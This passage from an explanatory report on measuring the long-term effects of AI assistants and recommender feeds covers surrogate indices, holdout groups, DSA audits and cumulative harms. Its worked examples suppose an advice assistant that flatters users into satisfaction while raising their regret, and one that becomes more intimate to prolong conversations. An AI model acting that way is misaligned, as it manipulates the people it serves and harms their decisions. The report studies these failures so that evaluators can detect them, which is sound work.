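The same thing could happen in any system that updates on its users' behaviour. Suppose the advice assistant starts suggesting that users who write at two in the morning get some rest, and many reply warmly. If the assistant's memory records that these people like personal concern, its later replies may become more intimate and the conversations longer. If the provider also trains the next version on the users' replies, the change will reach people who never received the suggestion, including the control group.

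The provider should therefore keep measuring for weeks after it withdraws the suggestion, and should compare the assistant's later replies in the two groups as well as the users' later behaviour. It should keep the trial's conversations out of training until the trial ends. It should also measure sleep, or at least ask users about it, because time spent in the app can't show whether they slept.

### AI agents as auditors

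Scripted accounts follow rules too simple to explore how a feed adapts to different people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the scripts with language models and ran 1,120 agents on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Each agent had one of 14 personas built from census data and a survey of political types. The agent read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

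Within each persona, the team randomly assigned 80 accounts to a standard profile or to one with a different age, gender or location. The agents behind these accounts followed the same instructions, so any systematic difference between their feeds came from X's response to the profile. An auditor can't make this comparison with human volunteers, because 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds differ in much more than the age on their profiles.

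The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the newest-first feed. Changing a profile detail had little effect on average, but it had statistically significant effects for some personas. These effects were about twice as common as chance alone would produce, which suggests that roughly half of them were real.

This method takes few resources to show how a platform treats many kinds of account, but it doesn't measure effects on people. The agents may also behave unlike the people they imitate, as the simulated patients did in the British study of medical questions. Unrealistic behaviour is a bigger problem for claims about what a typical user sees than for comparisons between profiles, where it is the same on both sides.

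### Gaming a published measure

Once a regulator publishes a measure of harmful content, a platform can gain by lowering its score without reducing the harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses one way to do this, replacing an item with an equivalent version that the auditor's software scores as safer.

For example, suppose a fifth of a teenager's recommendations are one harmful dieting video. The software scores the video 0.9 for harm with one caption and 0.1 with another, and scores everything else 0. The feed's average score is then

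0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 with the first caption

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 with the second

The teenager watches the same video whichever caption the platform uses. To correct the score, Burnat and Davidson group equivalent versions and give each version the highest score in its group. The feed then scores 0.18 with either caption.

This also lets the auditor work out how bad a feed with a passing score could be. If every harmful item scores at least α (alpha), then

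harmful share of the feed ≤ average score ÷ α

In one of the paper's examples, a feed passes if its average score is 0.20 or less. With the remedy, α is 0.85, so at most 23.5% of a passing feed is harmful. Without it, α is 0.10 and the limit is 200%, which doesn't rule out even an entirely harmful feed.

The guarantee depends on the auditor's list of equivalent versions. A platform could evade it by inventing a new kind of caption or by disputing that two captions mean the same thing. Burnat and Davidson tested the method on artificial examples rather than a real feed, and the guarantee limits exposure rather than injury. A platform could not fool a study of teenagers' eating habits by changing a caption, though it might still try to influence which teenagers the auditor could reach.

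### What the Digital Services Act requires

Scores like these matter more now that European law requires audits. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. As Peers (2026) summarises in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, reduce them, and undergo independent audits. They must also offer at least one recommender option that does not profile the user, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

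The Act defines systemic risks partly by their consequences, as "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as elections, public health and children, but the companies' reports mostly don't cover consequences. Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed this year's risk assessments and audits on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, and noted that these documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. That figure doesn't show what share of such videos TikTok caught, or whether the labels changed what anyone believed.

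Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub's argument is a prediction about what people would do if it checked ages, and introducing the checks at different times in different countries could help to test it.

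The Commission has also acted against several platforms. It fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, and X is challenging the decision with the support of the US government (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). It has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram break the law through features that encourage addictive use (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). In November it told TikTok to change its main feed because of the risk to children and vulnerable users. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

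It is still unclear whether any of this has made users better off. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk, lists improvements that the Commission claims, such as more ways to opt out of personalised adverts, but these are changes to services rather than to people's lives. The Commission could learn more by asking a platform to introduce a required change to randomly chosen users first. If TikTok has to alter its feed, for example, it could give the other users the new feed a few months later, and comparing the two groups in the meantime would show whether the change improves sleep or mood.

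In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because, as Bruns notes, the Act has no category for large AI platforms.

### Auditing a chatbot

Chatbots are harder to audit than feeds for two reasons. A chatbot writes each answer for one private conversation, so an outsider can't look up what other people received. Chatbots also have no equivalent of a feed's newest-first version to use as a baseline, so the auditor has to choose one, such as the previous version, the same chatbot with its memory off, or a search engine.

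Test accounts transfer most easily, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) used this approach on Reddit Answers, which answers questions by summarizing Reddit users' posts. They turned real posts from 20 advice and support communities into 10,000 questions and asked each one three times. The answers varied, mainly because the system retrieved different discussions each time, so an auditor who asks a question only once may mistake chance for a pattern. Using the original discussions as a baseline, they found that formal, directive comments were more likely to reach the answer than accounts of personal experience.

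An auditor who asks only single questions will miss behavior that develops over a long relationship with a chatbot. The auditor could instead have AI agents pose as users and talk to the chatbot for weeks, with its memory on for some and off for others, and check whether flattery increases. But this would still show only how the chatbot replies to simulated users.

Donated conversations contain real users' messages, but they also contain private information, sometimes about other people, and users who donate may have less to hide than users who don't. The auditor can send a donated message to another version of the system and compare the two replies. This works for only one reply at a time. The user would have written something else after a different reply, so the rest of the donated conversation is no longer a valid comparison.

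An auditor can also pay users to change a setting, as Gauthier and colleagues did. To study a chatbot's memory, the auditor would randomly choose some people who use it to turn it off and some who don't to turn it on, and would later ask everyone in both groups about their decisions and relationships. The trial should test both changes because turning the memory off won't undo habits or beliefs that people have already formed.

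A browser extension could remove flattery from a chatbot's replies before the user reads them, but the chatbot's record of the conversation would still contain the flattery, and its next reply would build on it. Feeds don't have this problem. Researchers can avoid it by giving participants a separate chat page that connects to the same model, so that the edited reply becomes part of the record. But participants then use an unfamiliar product that lacks the chatbot's stored memory of their earlier conversations.

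Only the provider can randomly assign versions inside the real product, including its phone app. For the advice assistant, outside researchers could choose the outcomes and analyse the results while the provider assigns the versions and keeps the conversations on its own computers. The researchers would need a log of changes, which the Meta study lacked, covering the assistant's model, instructions, memory and filters.

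## Deciding before the outcomes have arrived

The provider of the advice assistant can't know how many people will regret a decision within a year until the year is over, but it has only days or weeks to decide whether to release the model. If it replaces its model every few months, the version in the trial will no longer be in use when the result comes in.

Online platforms also have to make decisions before long-term outcomes arrive. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a one-day workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Most of these experiments last between three days and three months, and the platforms use the results to predict outcomes that matter over quarters or years. The paper notes that chatbot makers may face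 a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Doctors use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival, and the provider might use satisfaction a week after the conversation as a surrogate for regret. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one forecast:

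1. Take past data that include both the surrogates and the final outcome, and estimate E[U | S, X]. This is the expected outcome U for a person with surrogate measurements S and background characteristics X, such as age.
2. In the new trial, use this estimate to predict the outcome for each person from their own S and X.
3. Average the predictions in each group and subtract one average from the other.

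The past data don't have to come from a trial, and nobody in them has to have used the new version.

Suppose the provider's records show that satisfied users regret 1.7% of their decisions and dissatisfied users regret 2.7%. In a two-week trial, 70% of people are satisfied with the old version and 80% with the new one. The predicted rates of regret are

old version: 0.7 × 1.7% + 0.3 × 2.7% = 2.0%

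new version: 0.8 × 1.7% + 0.2 × 2.7% = 1.9%

so the provider expects 1,000 fewer regrets among a million advice-seekers and releases the new version. A year later, the true figure turns out to be 2.2%. The new version had won over the extra 10% of users by flattering them, and some of them went ahead with plans they would otherwise have reconsidered.

| Among a million advice-seekers | Regrets with the old version | Index's forecast for the new version | Actual regrets with the new version |
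|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 satisfied with either version | 11,900 | 11,900 | 11,900 |
| 100,000 satisfied only with the new version | 2,700 | 1,700 | 4,700 |
| 200,000 satisfied with neither | 5,400 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Total | 20,000 | 19,000 | 22,000 |

Regret rose even though satisfaction also rose and satisfied people had always regretted fewer decisions. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which the surrogate (here, satisfaction) gives the wrong sign for the effect on the outcome (regret).

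### What has to be true for the index to work

Athey and colleagues prove that the index gives the correct average effect under three assumptions. The first is that nothing except the recorded characteristics X influenced both which version people received and how they fared, which random assignment ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that the version affects regret only through the surrogates S, so people with the same S and X should have the same chance of regret whichever version they used. The third, called comparability, is that people with the same S and X have the same chance of regret in the past data as in the trial.

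Surrogacy fails in the example because satisfied users of the new version regret about 2.1% of their decisions, while satisfied users of the old version regret only 1.7%. The provider could not have seen this at release, because the trial data did not yet include any regrets and the past data did not include the new version. Athey and colleagues show that no test on two such datasets can reveal whether the assumptions hold.

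The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the surrogacy assumption for medical trials in 1989. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists his four criteria: the treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, the outcome depends on the surrogate, and the surrogate fully accounts for the treatment's effect on the outcome. Satisfaction meets all but the last. A provider could easily overlook this failure, because it can check the other three by looking for correlations. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the last criterion, full mediation, a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate can also meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another, so satisfaction might work well for a version with better facts and badly for one with a warmer tone.

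The index can be wrong even without flattery. Suppose people with easy decisions are more satisfied and less likely to have regrets, but satisfaction has no effect on regret. A version that pleases more people would then leave regret at 2.0%, but the index would still forecast 1.9%. The difficulty of the decision is a confounder, and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this kind of confounding makes an index overstate long-term effects, and can do so even when the early measurements capture every way the treatment affects the long-term outcome.

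Using several surrogates helps. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learns from informative adverts that people who click tend to buy. A clickbait advert then attracts many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone overestimates sales. Adding the time each person spends on the website reduces the error, because disappointed visitors leave quickly. The provider could similarly ask users whether they are satisfied and whether they can name the biggest risk in their plan, since flattery would probably raise their satisfaction but not help them name the risk.

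### How well surrogates have performed

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, using a randomised trial that had followed people for nine years. In Riverside, the programme had raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results, learned the relationship between early and late outcomes from three other places, and applied it to the first 18 months of data from Riverside. The index put the nine-year effect at 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over the first 18 months would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because much of the early gain faded.

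This result is impressive, but the researchers already knew the long-term result when they judged that 18 months of data was enough. With nine months of data the index gave an estimate of 4.2 points, and with three months it gave 1.1. Someone working in real time would not have known when to stop waiting. The data also failed a test of comparability at 18 months, but the discrepancy was small. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several earlier trials.

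*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 versions. It compares the index's forecasts from the first 14 days with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the versions with such a benefit. The index would not have launched any version that proved significantly harmful. The researchers argue that missing about a third of the beneficial versions is acceptable because Netflix can run many more tests if it uses shorter ones.

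The 95% figure is less reassuring for a safety evaluator than it looks. About four in five versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched the 63-day result about 80% of the time. The index also predicted a 63-day average from the first 14 days of that same average. Predicting regret from satisfaction is much harder because they are different things.

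The platforms' experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign, and that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a surrogate. For the provider, that measurement would be regret after one month. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that such measures can work poorly for infrequent, one-time events, and leaving a job or a marriage is such an event. They also report that short-term and long-term effects more often have opposite signs when a platform changes how it judges the quality of its content.

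| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | People spent less time on it | After a year, they spent more than the control group |
| Facebook removed ranking rules against clickbait and similar content for some users | After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the comparison group |

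People like a flattering assistant, as they do clickbait, before they discover its downsides. So the fact that reversals are generally rare is weak evidence that satisfaction is a safe way to judge a change in tone. The outcomes in the table are also commercial, and a user who keeps coming back to an assistant may still be worse off for it.

### Content scores as surrogates

A content score is a surrogate available even earlier, before any user has read an output. A provider that releases a version because an autograder scores it higher assumes that the version affects people only through what the rubric measures. The Kenyan trial of an assistant for clinicians in effect tested this assumption for expert ratings and did not confirm it.

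A provider can test its own score against past trials. Here are invented results from four such trials, each comparing an old version with a new one.

| What the new version changed | Content score out of 100 | Regrets per million advice-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate facts | 5 points higher | 2,100 fewer |
| Questions about debts and dependants | 3 points higher | 1,800 fewer |
| Shorter answers | 1 point higher | 200 fewer |
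| Warmer tone | 4 points higher | 2,300 more |

Going by the score, the provider would have approved all four versions, including the one that did serious damage. The provider could reasonably keep relying on the score for changes to facts and questions, but not for changes to tone. Even this conclusion requires large trials. With 82,000 advice-seekers in each group, every figure in the last column has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1,400, so the provider can't tell whether shorter answers helped or hurt.

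Within each trial, the provider can also compare users of the old and new versions whose answers received the same score. If users of the new version still have more regrets, the score is missing something that matters. Athey and colleagues ran the equivalent check on the job-training data. Once they accounted for 18 months of early results, the programme made almost no further difference to employment, as surrogacy requires.

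Netflix judges a surrogate by the decisions it would have produced. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company compared an old and a new metric on 123 past tests by estimating the total gain from launching whatever scored best on each. The new metric did better, and Netflix adopted it. This approach suits a content score, which can lead to good releases even if it measures the size of an effect poorly. But a metric can work well on average and still fail for some groups of users, so *PROXIMA* (2026) looks for those groups as well as scoring an existing metric's reliability. For example, a content score might predict regret well for people choosing between two job offers but badly for people in a crisis.

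Three problems can make a surrogate look better than it is. One arises when a trial measures the surrogate and the outcome on the same people. If chance puts more cheerful people in one group, that group will report both more satisfaction and less regret, even if the two versions are identical. Over many trials, this creates a correlation between the measured effects on the surrogate and the outcome that the versions did not cause. Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to split each trial's users at random and measure the effect on the surrogate in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. An autograder score on a fixed set of test questions avoids the problem.

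A second problem with surrogates is that companies stop obviously bad experiments early. Their long trials therefore contain few harmful changes, so a surrogate gets the least testing on the cases that matter most for safety. A third problem is that teams can game a surrogate. A team might notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise and stop predicting activity on day 60. A content score can also stop predicting outcomes once a provider trains its model to raise that score.

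### Outcomes that arrive one at a time

Regrets don't all appear on the last day of the year. Some people report one after a week, and the provider would like to use these early reports without treating everybody else as content. Advertisers have this difficulty with purchases. Google reports that only 50% of the purchases and other responses from one type of campaign, and 40% from another, fall within its standard counting period of 30 days after a click or three days after viewing the advert. (Google sells these campaigns, so it has an interest in advertisers counting the later responses.)

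Olivier Chapelle proposed a solution in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014). The model estimates two things together: the chance p that a person will ever buy, and how long buyers take. If F is the share of purchases that arrive by a given day, the chance that someone who has not bought by that day will still do so is

p(1 − F) ÷ (1 − pF)

For example, if 10% of people who see an advert eventually buy, and half of those buyers do so within a week, someone who has not bought after a week still has a 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 5.3% chance of buying. A model that counted this person as a "no" would underestimate the purchase rate for every recent advert.

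The provider could apply this to regret. Suppose half of the year's regrets normally appear within three months. After three months, 1.0% of the old version's users and 0.9% of the new version's have reported one. Doubling both figures gives forecasts of 2.0% and 1.8% for the year, so the new version looks better. But flattery may also delay regret, because people who feel sure of a decision take longer to question it. If only 41% of the new version's regrets have appeared by then, the true rate is 0.9% ÷ 0.41, or 2.2%. It is hard to tell from early reports whether users have fewer regrets or just later ones, so the provider should not assume that an old pattern of delays applies to a version that changes how confident people feel.

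### Users who change with use

A person's tenth conversation with an assistant may affect them differently from the first. Google found a way to measure this kind of change in how people respond to its search adverts. Showing more adverts raises revenue at first, but people who see many poor ones gradually learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness. In an ordinary experiment, the immediate effect of the extra adverts makes the much smaller effect of this learning hard to detect.

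Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, add a second stage to the experiment to separate the immediate effect of showing more adverts from the effect of what users learn. In the first stage, one group sees more adverts for about three months while the other sees the usual number. In the second, both groups see the same adverts, so any difference in how often they click must come from what the first group learned.

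This design gives an answer only at the end. Google therefore runs a second experiment alongside it, showing the extra adverts to a new random set of users each day, for that day only. On any given day, these users and the long-term group see the same kind of page, but only the long-term group has months of experience with it. The difference in how the two groups behave measures how much the long-term group has learned so far.

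Willingness to click changed steeply at first and then levelled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked before drove the change, and the team used this finding to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. As a result, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The prediction model rests on few data points because each one took a study of about three months. The model also does not cover changes to the page's design.

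The provider could copy the design by keeping one group on the new version for three months and then moving everyone to the same version. If people who spent those months with a flattering assistant then question its advice less than the other group does, they have learned to trust it too much. The assistant's memory complicates this, because the same version will respond differently to people if it has stored different conversations with them. The provider would have to clear the assistant's memory for both groups or accept that it is measuring the combined change in the user and the assistant.

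*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study of chatbots that adapt to their users, shows how early and late results can differ even within a week. The study analysed 992 people who each discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model with no information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a questionnaire.

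On the first day, people with either personalised model were less willing to follow its advice than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with the summaries and 0.41 with the profile. Researchers running a one-day trial would have concluded that personalisation makes people more cautious. But willingness rose in every group, and it rose faster in the profile group. By a rough calculation, that group had closed about half of the gap by the fifth day. The evidence for this faster rise is weak (p = 0.046, without correction for the many outcomes tested). The first-day result is also puzzling, because the model with summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the difference may have come from the wording of the instructions that told the models to personalise.

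Most of the other changes came with repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. All three groups came to feel closer to the AI and to rate it as more competent and useful. After five days, people in the control and summary groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than at the start, but the profile group did not show this decline for friends and experts. Every participant used an AI, so the study can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of spending five days thinking about relationships. It also analysed only people who finished all five sessions, and it measured their attitudes rather than what happened in their relationships. A provider that wants to know whether an effect is still growing should measure it at several points, and should not treat the last measurement as permanent unless the effect has levelled off.

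### Long-term holdout groups

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that a company needs at least a few to validate a surrogate index. These experiments usually rely on a holdout group, a small random set of users who don't receive a change when everybody else does. The provider can then release the new version after two weeks and still learn its effect on regret a year later. Some holdouts last much longer. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used Facebook's holdout group as a nine-year experiment on how adverts affect users.

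For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 2.0% to 2.2%, the provider would have to keep about 42,000 of its million advice-seekers on the old version and follow up with everyone in both groups. Compared with giving everyone the new version, this would leave about 42 more people with regrets if the new version lowers the rate to 1.9%, and about 84 fewer if it raises the rate to 2.2%.

The provider also has to keep an old model running for a year, with its own servers and maintenance. It should apply urgent safety fixes to both groups, even though this weakens the comparison, because nobody should remain exposed to a known danger for a measurement. If the provider releases four versions during the year, a single holdout group can be used to measure their combined effect but not the effect of each version. Measuring each one would require a separate holdout for each release, and four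 times as many people. Some effects spread too widely or take too long for any holdout to capture.

A company that keeps a holdout still has to decide early. The holdout mainly helps by limiting the damage from a wrong decision, if the company has said in advance what result would make it withdraw the version. Even if the version is no longer in use when the result arrives, the result adds another case to the evidence about which surrogates to trust.

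### Carrying a result over to a new version

A trial's result belongs to the version it tested. If a hospital completes a trial of one model and then receives a more accurate one, it can't be sure that patients will do better, but it would be wasteful to ignore the first trial. A July 2026 method from Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, uses earlier data to calculate a range for the untested model's effect. Researchers run the new model on the old trial's patients and check each prediction against the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. They then make four assumptions:

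- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
- People trust a model more where it is more accurate. When two models make the same prediction, the more accurate model therefore does at least as much good if the prediction is right, and at least as much harm if it is wrong.
- One kind of prediction, such as raising no alert, leaves doctors acting as they would without the model. (The method works without this assumption, but the range may be wider.)
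- The outcome has a known best and worst value.

In an invented example, the earlier data come from doctors who worked without a model. The new model raises an alert when it predicts pneumonia.

| New model's prediction | Share of patients | Recovered without a model | Would recover with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct alert | 15% | 60% | 60% to 100% |
| False alert | 5% | 80% | 0% to 80% |
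| All patients | 100% | 85% | 81% to 91% |

Without an alert, nothing changes. A correct alert can't make the outcome worse, so 60% is the minimum, and a false alert can't make it better, so 80% is the maximum. The final range runs from four points worse than having no model to six points better, so the hospital would still need a trial. If an earlier trial had included a model that raised some of the same alerts, its results could narrow the range.

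The researchers tested the method in five simulations based on records from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before deciding on bail. The method's ranges all contained the true value. On an outcome scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.12 to 0.45 wide, compared with 0.28 to 0.80 for an earlier method. The new ranges tended to be widest where the new model raised many alerts that the old data did not cover. The researchers programmed the judges' behaviour themselves, so the results show that the calculation works when people behave roughly as assumed. Trial data can't prove the assumptions but can sometimes refute them, for instance if patients did better on average when a model was wrong.

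The method works only if every case has a known correct answer and the predictions fall into a few categories. The prediction also must not influence the correct answer. This rules out survival forecasts that doctors use to choose a treatment, as in the radiotherapy example, because the treatment affects who survives.

Most of what the advice assistant does falls outside these limits. Nobody can look up afterwards whether a woman should have left her husband, and two versions can give the same recommendation but word it in ways that lead people to act differently. The provider could apply the method to narrow questions with a few possible answers, such as whether someone who resigns will owe a tax penalty. For everything else, the provider needs to run a new short trial of each version, using surrogates that have predicted regret in earlier holdouts for the same kind of change.

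## Estimating cumulative, indirect and distant effects

A randomised trial can completely fail to detect an effect if interference spreads it equally to both groups. Suppose a court can hear 1,000 small claims a month and receives 900. Five companies each release an assistant that helps people file claims, and each assistant adds 30 claims a month. The first three bring the total to 990, which the court can handle. All five bring it to 1,050, so the backlog grows by 50 cases a month. After a year the backlog is 600 cases, and anyone who files a claim waits about 18 days longer, including people who have never used AI.

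A trial that gave any one of these assistants to randomly chosen claimants might well show that they recover more money than the others. It would show no effect on waiting times, because both groups join the same queue. Detecting the delay requires studying the court and all five products together.

### Small harms that add up

Environmental regulators define a cumulative effect as the effect of one action added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. The definition comes from US regulations that have since been rescinded. *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, a chapter of a 1997 US government handbook, explains how to apply it. More than 400 agencies may make decisions that affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta, and each agency can reasonably regard its own part as minor.

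Small effects of AI advice can also add up. Suppose a million people all use the same five AI products for advice. Without them, 2.0% would regret a decision within a year, and each product raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. Every provider treats a rise of less than 0.2 points as insignificant, so all five products pass. Together they raise the rate to 2.5%, which means 5,000 more people regret a decision.

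If the products arrive one at a time, the baseline rises with each one, as it does with marginal risk, and the fifth provider measures only the rise from 2.4% to 2.5%. IAIA's *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, a 2017 guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment, warns against judging a project's effects "compared to" those of other actions. Assessors should consider them "in addition to" the others, because the total is what matters to those affected. The fifth provider should therefore report the total as well as its own 0.1 percentage points.

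The five harms are also hard to detect separately. A trial with 82,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, so a result of 0.1 could easily be chance. But if all five trials found a rise of about 0.1, a regulator could pool them and get an average of 0.1 with a margin of only about 0.06, which is clearly above zero. A trial that gave people either all five products or none would need about 14,000 people per group to detect the combined effect, compared with about 320,000 to detect the effect of one product. No single provider could run that trial, but independent researchers could, much as Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services at once.

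A joint trial also avoids assuming that the harms add up. Effects can reinforce each other, as those of some pesticides do, or partly cancel out. Someone who hears the same encouragement from five assistants may become far more confident than if she had heard it from only one, but if the first has already convinced her, the other four add nothing.

Environmental assessors estimate cumulative effects by starting with the thing affected, such as a river or a fishery, instead of the project. They ask how its condition has been changing, what else is putting pressure on it and how much more it can take before asking how much the new project would add. The other pressures and the remaining capacity matter because many systems have a threshold. In the court example, each assistant adds the same 30 claims, but the first three cause no backlog, while the fourth and fifth do. If the threshold is unknown,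 the American handbook suggests comparing the total with a public goal, which for a court might be a maximum waiting time.

Assessors have often neglected cumulative effects. The handbook cites a study of 89 short environmental assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. American agencies were writing about 45,000 short assessments a year and only 450 full statements, so the small decisions whose effects add up got the least analysis. More recently, *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* found that few assessments meaningfully considered how cumulative impacts interact. The *Good Practice Handbook on Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (2013), from IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, offers companies a six-step process, but an AI company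 that followed it would still need data from its rivals.

### Comparing places before and after

When an effect reaches people who don't use the product, an evaluator can compare whole places. Ecologists do this with a before-after-control-impact design. To study a new factory, for example, they count the fish in the river below it and in a similar river with no factory, both before and after it opens. The estimate is

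effect = (I₁ − I₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where I is the affected place, C is the control, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

Suppose the provider of the advice assistant launches it in only one of two regions and surveys randomly chosen adults in both, whether or not they use it.

| Adults who regret a major decision | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
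| Region with the assistant | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
| Region without it | 2.2% | 2.5% | +0.3 points |
| Estimated effect | | | +0.3 points |

Looking only at the first region would have suggested an effect of 0.6 points, and comparing the two regions only after the launch would have suggested 0.1.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that regret would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the assistant. If a large employer in the first region closed that year and the closure alone raised regret by 0.2 points, the assistant's effect was only 0.1. The provider can check whether regret changed similarly in the two regions in earlier years, but even if it did, something else may have affected them differently in the year of the launch. Because a closure can affect a whole region at once, adding more regions helps with this problem, but surveying more people in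 the same regions does not. Ecologists prefer several control sites for the same reason.

Finding a control group is difficult now that people use AI almost everywhere. The best option is for the provider to release a new product in randomly chosen regions first. People in the other regions will still be using other AI products, so the comparison can estimate what the new product adds but can't estimate the effect of AI as a whole.

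Interruptions in access can help estimate these effects. Italians lost official access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. That is long enough to observe changes in how people work, but too short to observe later effects such as whether they regret a divorce. Some people will also have bypassed the block.

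Researchers can also compare places with more and less exposure. Suppose 60% of claimants use AI in one group of courts and 20% in another, and waiting times rise four days more in the first group. If the delay is proportional to use, going from no use to universal use would add ten days (4 ÷ 0.4). But delay is not proportional to use in a queue with a threshold, so this estimate could be badly wrong. Courts where many people use AI may also differ in other ways that affect their queues.

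### How accurate impact predictions have been

If no comparison is available before a decision, the evaluator has to predict the effects. Environmental agencies have published such predictions for decades, and a few researchers have checked whether they came true.

Paul Culhane describes one of the most detailed audits in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), a volume of conference papers. The audit found 1,105 forecasts in 29 American environmental impact statements, on projects from dams to housing estates. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts gave any figures, and only one stated a numerical probability. The team picked 239 forecasts to check against what had happened, but had adequate measurements for only 53% of them. For the rest, it relied on interviews, documents and simple yes-or-no facts.

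Of the 239 forecasts, 65 (27%) were close to the outcome. Another 64 counted as accurate mainly because they were too vague to be wrong. For example, the forecast that a local school system had "sufficient capacity" for the children of a new development would have been true whether enrolment fell slightly or doubled. Only 15 forecasts (6%) were clearly inconsistent with the outcome. One of these was that bullets from a police firing range could never reach a planned housing estate, but a few dozen did in 1983. The rest fell in between, often because the effect was larger or smaller than predicted.

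Some forecasts failed for reasons outside the project. The US Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a channel near Boston by predicting that larger tankers would use it. Fewer did, because the power station that had been their main customer closed at about the same time. Economic forecasts were the least accurate of the four subject groups, and forecasts about controversial effects were even less accurate. Agencies generally kept their promises to reduce harm.

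The team interviewed 120 people familiar with the projects and learned of only three effects that the statements had missed entirely. This is encouraging, but interviews are a poor way to find slow or widespread effects, which local people may not connect with the project.

Later audits had similar trouble finding predictions they could test. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects and could audit 56% of them. Of those, 79% were accurate or nearly so, which is about 44% of the original total. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* cites R. C. Buckley's 1991 review of 181 Australian statements, which found the predictions less than 50% accurate. The audits defined accuracy differently, so their percentages don't show which country's assessors were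 better.

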